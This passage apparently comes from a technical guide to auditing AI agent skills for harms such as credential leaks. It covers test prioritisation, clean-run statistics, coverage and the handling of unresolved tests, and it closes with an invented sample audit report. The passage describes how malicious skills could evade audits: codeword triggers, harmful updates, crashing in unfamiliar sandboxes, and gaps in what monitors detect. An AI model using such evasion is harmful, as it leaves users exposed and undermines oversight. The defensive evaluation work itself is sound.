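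That estimate is probably too optimistic. The exposure levels and the judgements of malice came from the same study, so broad access alone may have made a skill look more suspicious. The registry would also have to rank skills by what they can do rather than by their declared tools, since most authors who declared any tools left some out. An attacker who packs a skill's contents might make it look less powerful than it is.

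The ranking should also account for the number of users, because the same leak does more harm in a popular skill. This could conflict with ranking skills by the chance of finding a problem. A widely used calendar skill from a known publisher may be less likely to leak than a new skill with ten users, but a leak in it would affect many more people. A registry has to decide whether it wants to remove the most harmful skills or protect the most users.

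An auditor can also reduce testing by grouping near-identical skills, running full tests on one or two and checking the rest for differences. In the data from Liu and colleagues, one publisher's copies of a single template made up more than half of the confirmed malicious skills. Skills in such a group come closer to behaving alike than those in most groupings, but a publisher could hide one harmful skill among many harmless copies, so any differences need their own tests.

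Whatever ranking the auditor uses, some skills will rank too low to be tested, and an attacker who learns the ranking can try to place a malicious skill among them. The auditor should therefore reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the skills that the filter cleared, so that nobody can predict which ones will be tested.

Suppose SkillSpector's static scan has cleared 28,441 of the 40,000 skills, including about 71 harmful ones. SkillSentry can test a random 1,000 of the cleared skills in 33 hours, and should find two or three harmful skills and wrongly flag about 41 clean ones. This adds little to the total found, but it lets the auditor check whether the filter is working. If attackers had disguised their skills so well that the filter caught only 10% of them, the same sample would contain about 12 harmful skills instead of two or three. Once review had separated these from the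 false alarms, the auditor would have good reason to stop relying on the filter.

The static scan, the targeted tests of what it flags and the random sample together take about 443 hours, a third of the time needed to run SkillSentry on everything. The auditor can draw the sample in proportion to the size of each group, such as skills for email, files or payments, so that no large group is left out by chance. If the tests find more harmful skills in one group than in the others, the next round of targeted tests should start with that group.

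Skills need retesting when they change. If a tenth of the skills in a marketplace of 40,000 change each month, SkillSentry needs about 133 machine-hours a month to test every new version. Testing only first versions would save that time, but an attacker could then publish a harmless skill and add the harmful part in an update.

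## When to stop, and what a clean result supports

Most skills in a marketplace are harmless, so most audits end without finding a violation. The auditor could take a clean result to mean that the skill never does harm, that it seldom does harm in ordinary use, or that it did no harm under a particular list of conditions. Each claim needs different evidence, so when to stop testing depends on which claim the auditor wants to make.

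### Why no number of runs can rule a behaviour out

Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and predict how it will behave under the loads in between. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, repeats Rushby's argument that software doesn't allow this, because a small change in the input can send a program down a completely different path. The file organiser sends auth.json but not auth.txt, so the auditor can't infer anything about .json files from a thousand clean runs on .txt files.

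Böhme thinks testers can still estimate the remaining risk, because some statistical methods don't assume that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour, and because programs with a branch that almost never runs are unusual. The second reason is less reassuring for skills, because an attacker can write such a branch on purpose, as in the skills that wait for a codeword.

Böhme also warns that a statistical guarantee covers only the faults that the tester's checks can recognise. If the auditor's monitors miss one transfer in five, a 1% limit on the rate of recorded transfers becomes a 1.25% limit on the rate of actual transfers. If the monitors can't detect a certain kind of transfer at all, clean runs put no limit on how often it happens.

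A user who must be certain that the organiser sends nothing can run the agent without network access, which works no matter what the skill contains.

### How many clean runs show that a behaviour is rare

As in the earlier calculations, if a skill does harm in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

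(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the auditor can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The exact number of runs for a 1% limit is 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests of AI models.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% limit on the rate | Rule of three |
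|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, no more than one such audit in 20 would come out clean. It isn't the probability that the skill's true rate is below the limit, which also depends on how common harmful skills are.

A clean result doesn't show that the rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that 299 trials will miss a 1-in-200 event 22% of the time, and even 1,000 trials will miss it about 0.7% of the time.

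The limit also applies only to the mix of tasks the auditor sampled. With the invented odds used earlier, the organiser leaks in 0.06% of generic runs, so 300 runs have an 84% chance of coming out clean. The auditor would be correct to state that the rate is below 1%, but when a developer asks the agent to tidy a project folder containing auth.json, the organiser would still leak the file 60% of the time. Kaur therefore requires, besides a large enough sample, that the test inputs resemble those in real use and that good behaviour on them extend to inputs outside the test.

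Even if a leak rate just under 1% holds for real users, a popular skill that people run 100,000 times a day would leak nearly 1,000 times a day. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. Kaur argues that when harms are rare enough, no affordable set of fixed prompts can provide the evidence, and that evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

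Registries face a further problem because they test many skills. If 100 skills each leak in 1% of runs, about five of them will pass a 300-run test by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses limits that hold for many unseen events at once. With the simplest correction, a registry that wants 95% confidence that its 1% limits hold for all 1,000 skills at once needs 986 clean runs per skill.

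Resubmission weakens the test in a similar way. A publisher whose skill leaks in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-run test on each try, and a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. A registry should therefore carry failed results over from one submission to the next.

The arithmetic also assumes that one run doesn't affect the next. Böhme recommends restoring the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test, which virtual machines and containers make possible. For an agent, that state includes its stored memory. But restoring the memory prevents any behaviour that depends on an earlier session, so an auditor who suspects such behaviour should treat the sequence of sessions as one run.

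### What clean targeted tests show

Targeted tests aren't a random sample of ordinary use, so the auditor can't use them to estimate how often users will be harmed. Clean runs do put an upper limit on the estimated rate of the behaviour under the condition tested, but that limit is still high after only a few runs. After ten clean runs with auth.json in the folder, the organiser could still leak in up to 26% of runs under that condition.

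Adding up runs from different conditions doesn't solve this. Twelve conditions with 25 clean runs each make 300 runs, but the limit for any one condition is still 11%. The 1% limit applies only to the average across the twelve, and the conditions don't occur equally often in real use.

Clean targeted runs can nevertheless be strong evidence against a specific suspicion. Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing how likely it would be if the harmful hypothesis were true and if it were false:

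[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that one run shows the harm if the hypothesis is true, and q₀ is the chance if it is false. We multiply the prior odds that the skill is harmful by this ratio to get the new odds. For the organiser, we can take q₀ to be zero.

| Clean runs | Ratio | Effect on the odds that the skill leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 generic runs | 0.84 | They fall by about a sixth |
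| 3 runs under the right condition | 0.064 | They fall to about a sixteenth |
| 3 runs under a condition that has a 70% chance of being right | 0.345 | They fall to about a third |

With the uncertain condition, no number of clean runs can bring the ratio below 0.3, because there is a 30% chance that the auditor tested the wrong thing.

A high detection rate doesn't by itself make a clean result informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test shows harm 90% of the time whether the model is safe or unsafe, so a clean result provides no evidence about which it is. An auditor could end up with such a test by asking the agent to upload files so forcefully that it does so whichever skill is installed.

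When harm takes several steps, what a clean result supports depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an evaluator starts an agent at each milestone of a dangerous task and the agent fails every time. In its example, the agent has failed ten times at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this for up to 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted calculation), counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record supports it for only 10 attempts.

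A skill that stores its progress resembles the second case. Suppose an organiser must save a list of credential files and later send them, and each step has a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 20 attempts, the chance of completing both steps is about 0.2% if a failed attempt erases the list and 1.7% if the list survives. The bounds that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive also assume, though the audit doesn't test this, that no step is ever more likely to succeed in use than in the audit, whatever happened beforehand.

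### Estimating what the runs have not yet shown

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs. Auditors can learn more from the variety of behaviour in them. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

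types seen exactly once / number of runs.

For a skill, a type might be "reads a file outside the user's folder" or "contacts a new domain". If 200 runs show 12 types that appear only once, each in a different run, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. This is because a run picked at random from the 200 has a 6% chance of containing a type absent from the other 199. The next run has about the same chance of containing a type absent from the first 200.

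The rule of three would put the rate of recognised harm below 1.5% based on the same 200 clean runs, so Good-Turing doesn't give a tighter limit on harm. Good-Turing is useful because it covers behaviour the auditor has not classed as harmful and helps the auditor judge whether more runs of the same kind are worthwhile.

*STADS* (2018), Böhme's framework for software testing, applies the estimate to fuzzing. In one example, a fuzzer ran the image library libjpeg-turbo on random variations of image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the estimated chance was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes at either point.

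The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to when to stop. The last discovery was 18 minutes old at 12 hours but only 31 seconds old at 24 hours, when much less remained to find. An auditor who stops because the last few runs showed nothing new may stop too early. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give an example of a steadier rule, stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. For skills, the auditor could stop generic runs when the Good-Turing estimate falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

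One unusual run can inflate the estimate by showing several new types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, correct this by counting the runs that contain a type seen only once, rather than the types themselves. If five runs account for all 12 types in the earlier example, the estimate falls from 6% to 2.5%. The correction worked well on the font library Freetype2. After 24 hours of fuzzing, 425 pieces of code had appeared only once, but they formed 59 groups that had appeared together. When the fuzzer did the same number of runs again, 58 of those runs reached new code.

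The estimate also depends on how types are defined. If every file name is a separate type, nearly every run shows something new. Treating all network requests as one type would count the organiser's first leak the same way as an ordinary download. The estimate is also crude for small samples, since one type seen once in 20 runs gives 5%. If no type appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, so Lee and Böhme set the count of such types to one.

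### Why adaptive tests distort the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that every run comes from the same pool of conditions. Many fuzzers break this assumption by keeping inputs that reach new code and building the next inputs from them. RSA and SkillSentry also break it when they use one run to design another.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) describe an error in risk estimates that they call adaptive bias. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of reaching a particular fault rises, but standard estimates still include the early runs, when that chance was lower, and so put the risk far too low. A tester who relies on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the level they think they have already reached.

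Corrected estimates of the chance of new coverage can still be far off. Lee and Böhme tested three on eight programs with an adaptive fuzzer. One was at least 100 times too low on every program. The other two were typically about 30 to 70 times too high, which is the more cautious error.

Auditors should keep a separate set of generic runs, drawn at random from a fixed pool, and calculate the Good-Turing estimate only from those. They can adapt the targeted tests freely, because they judge those tests condition by condition.

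### What to count as coverage

Coverage is the share of something testable that the runs have reached. For a component, the auditor can count several things, and the organiser could leak undetected even if any one of them reached 100%:

| What the auditor counts | Out of | How the organiser's leak could still go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Tools in the profile | The agent uses all of them, but on harmless files |
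| Files opened and scripts run | Files in the package | The agent reads the .json rule while tidying photographs |
| Planned conditions reached | Conditions on the test list | The trigger isn't on the list |
| Pairs of conditions reached | All pairs from the list | The trigger needs three conditions at once |

Much of this can come from the trace. In RSA, the trace also lists which of the skill's instructions, resources and scripts were available to the agent. The auditor should count a condition only when the trace shows that the run reached the step that condition was meant to test, because the test plan shows only what the auditor intended.

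A coverage percentage also needs a sensible total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that no one can determine from a real program's code exactly how much of it is reachable. A skill's files are easy to count, but a Windows script won't run in a Linux sandbox, so 90% may be the most an audit can reach. A list of the files the agent never opened is more useful than the percentage because a reader can check them by hand.

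Coverage may also stop growing because something is blocking the tests. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes research into these obstacles, known as fuzz blockers. In a skill audit, a login that the sandbox can't complete would block tests in the same way.

Reaching new code is only loosely related to finding new faults. Lee and Böhme compared their estimated chance of reaching new code with the measured chance of finding a bug in four programs. Their estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the bug rate, and the plain Good-Turing estimate was over 100 times higher on every program and over 3,500 times higher on one. Most new code contains no bug, so these estimates err on the safe side as upper limits on the bug rate. But an auditor can't use them to convert a gain in coverage into an expected number of faults. The four programs were also conventional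 software, whereas much of a skill is prose, and an agent can open a prose file without following it.

### Why an unresolved test is not a pass

If a run stops before the suspected step, a harmful skill and a harmless one produce the same result. Both q₁ and q₀ are zero in Kaur's formula, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The run therefore shouldn't count as clean. If four of ten runs stop early and the other six are clean, the limit is 39% instead of the 26% for ten clean runs.

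An auditor who counts unresolved tests as passes could also certify many harmful skills. If 30 of 100 harmful skills never reach the harmful step during testing, all 30 would pass. Attackers could exploit this by making a skill crash or wait for a login whenever it detects an unfamiliar environment.

Under SkillSentry's rules, one unresolved test prevents a verdict of "no verified violation". Treating every unresolved test as a failure, though, would penalize harmless skills that need a paid account or unusual hardware. A registry can instead withhold approval until someone repairs the test or reads the relevant code, or approve the skill only for the uses the audit covered.

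### What reopens an audit

An audit result applies to one version of a skill, run by one agent in one environment. Kaur makes the same point about model safety tests, where the measured rate of harm depends on the model, the scoring, the sampling and how evaluators try to provoke harm.

A new version of the skill needs a new audit, even if the publisher changed only one line. Small changes to software can have large effects, and one sentence in SKILL.md can affect every task. The auditor can start with the tests that cite the changed files, then repeat a sample of the generic runs. Clean runs of the old version don't count towards the limit for the new one.

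Work on conventional software suggests that past data can help decide which changes to test most. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses measures such as how much of the changed code a fuzzer reaches to predict which days' changes introduce vulnerabilities. It covers 968 vulnerability reports from 15 C and C++ projects. In a simulation of five ways to allocate extra fuzzing, a simple regression needed the fewest extra sessions, about 92 for each vulnerability. A registry would have to collect its own data to do the same for skills.

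A skill can also change without a new release. Truong-Le and colleagues cite research in which malicious instructions led an agent to insert code into a harmless skill. Making the skill's folder read-only prevents this, and comparing its files with a stored hash reveals any change. Hashes don't help with a remote MCP server, whose operator can change its behaviour without the user seeing any new files, so auditors need to retest such servers on a schedule.

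A change of underlying model is a reason to repeat the audit, even if the skill stays the same. The experiments by Jin and colleagues described earlier showed how much agents can differ when given the same tampered files. A model that follows instructions more thoroughly may carry out a step that the old one skipped. The targeted tests are the best ones to repeat because they already contain the conditions under which such a step would matter.

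Installing another component can also affect whether a clean result still holds. RSA switches on only the skill under audit, so its clean results don't cover what happens when a second skill saves credentials in a folder that the organiser later tidies. Testing every combination is impossible, since 40,000 skills form about 800 million pairs. Auditors can prioritise popular skills that share files, stored memory or accounts with the one under audit.

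### A sample report for the file organiser

In this invented example, an auditor found that version 1.0 of the organiser sent auth.json to an outside address. The publisher removed the rule and released version 1.1, which also saves the user's sorting preferences for later sessions. The auditor repeated the three earlier tests and added one for the new feature.

| Targeted test of version 1.1 | Runs | Runs that reached the step | Violations | 95% limit on the rate |
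|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a folder containing auth.json | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Tidy a folder containing settings.json | 10 | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Tidy a folder containing auth.txt | 10 | 9 | 0 | 28% |
| Tidy a folder containing auth.json in a second session, using saved preferences | 10 | 0 | Unresolved | None |

The rest of the report records what the auditor tested and how far the results extend:

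| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | File organiser 1.1, with a hash of each file |
| Agent | OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro; no other skills installed |
| Monitoring | Tool calls, file access, network requests and stored memory |
| Generic runs | 300 requests drawn at random from a pool of everyday office tasks; no violations |
| Limit from the generic runs | Below 1% of runs with the skill installed; below 18% of runs that open the skill, since only 15 did |
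| Behaviour not yet seen | 6 of the 300 runs contained a type seen only once, so about 2% of further runs should show something new |
| Files reached | 5 of 6; the agent never opened setup-windows.bat |
| Combination not covered | auth.json together with saved preferences |
| Reason for the unresolved test | The sandbox erased the saved preferences between sessions |
| Verdict | Unresolved |
| Claim supported | The agent sent no files out in 39 completed runs under the first three targeted conditions |
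| Claim not supported | Version 1.1 never sends credentials |
| Next step | Keep the preferences between sessions and repeat the unresolved test |
| Reopen if | Any file in the skill changes, the agent's model or harness changes, or the user adds a skill that shares its files or memory |

If ten runs of the repaired test all come out clean, the verdict becomes "no verified violation", with an upper limit of 26% on the violation rate in the second-session condition. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean runs.
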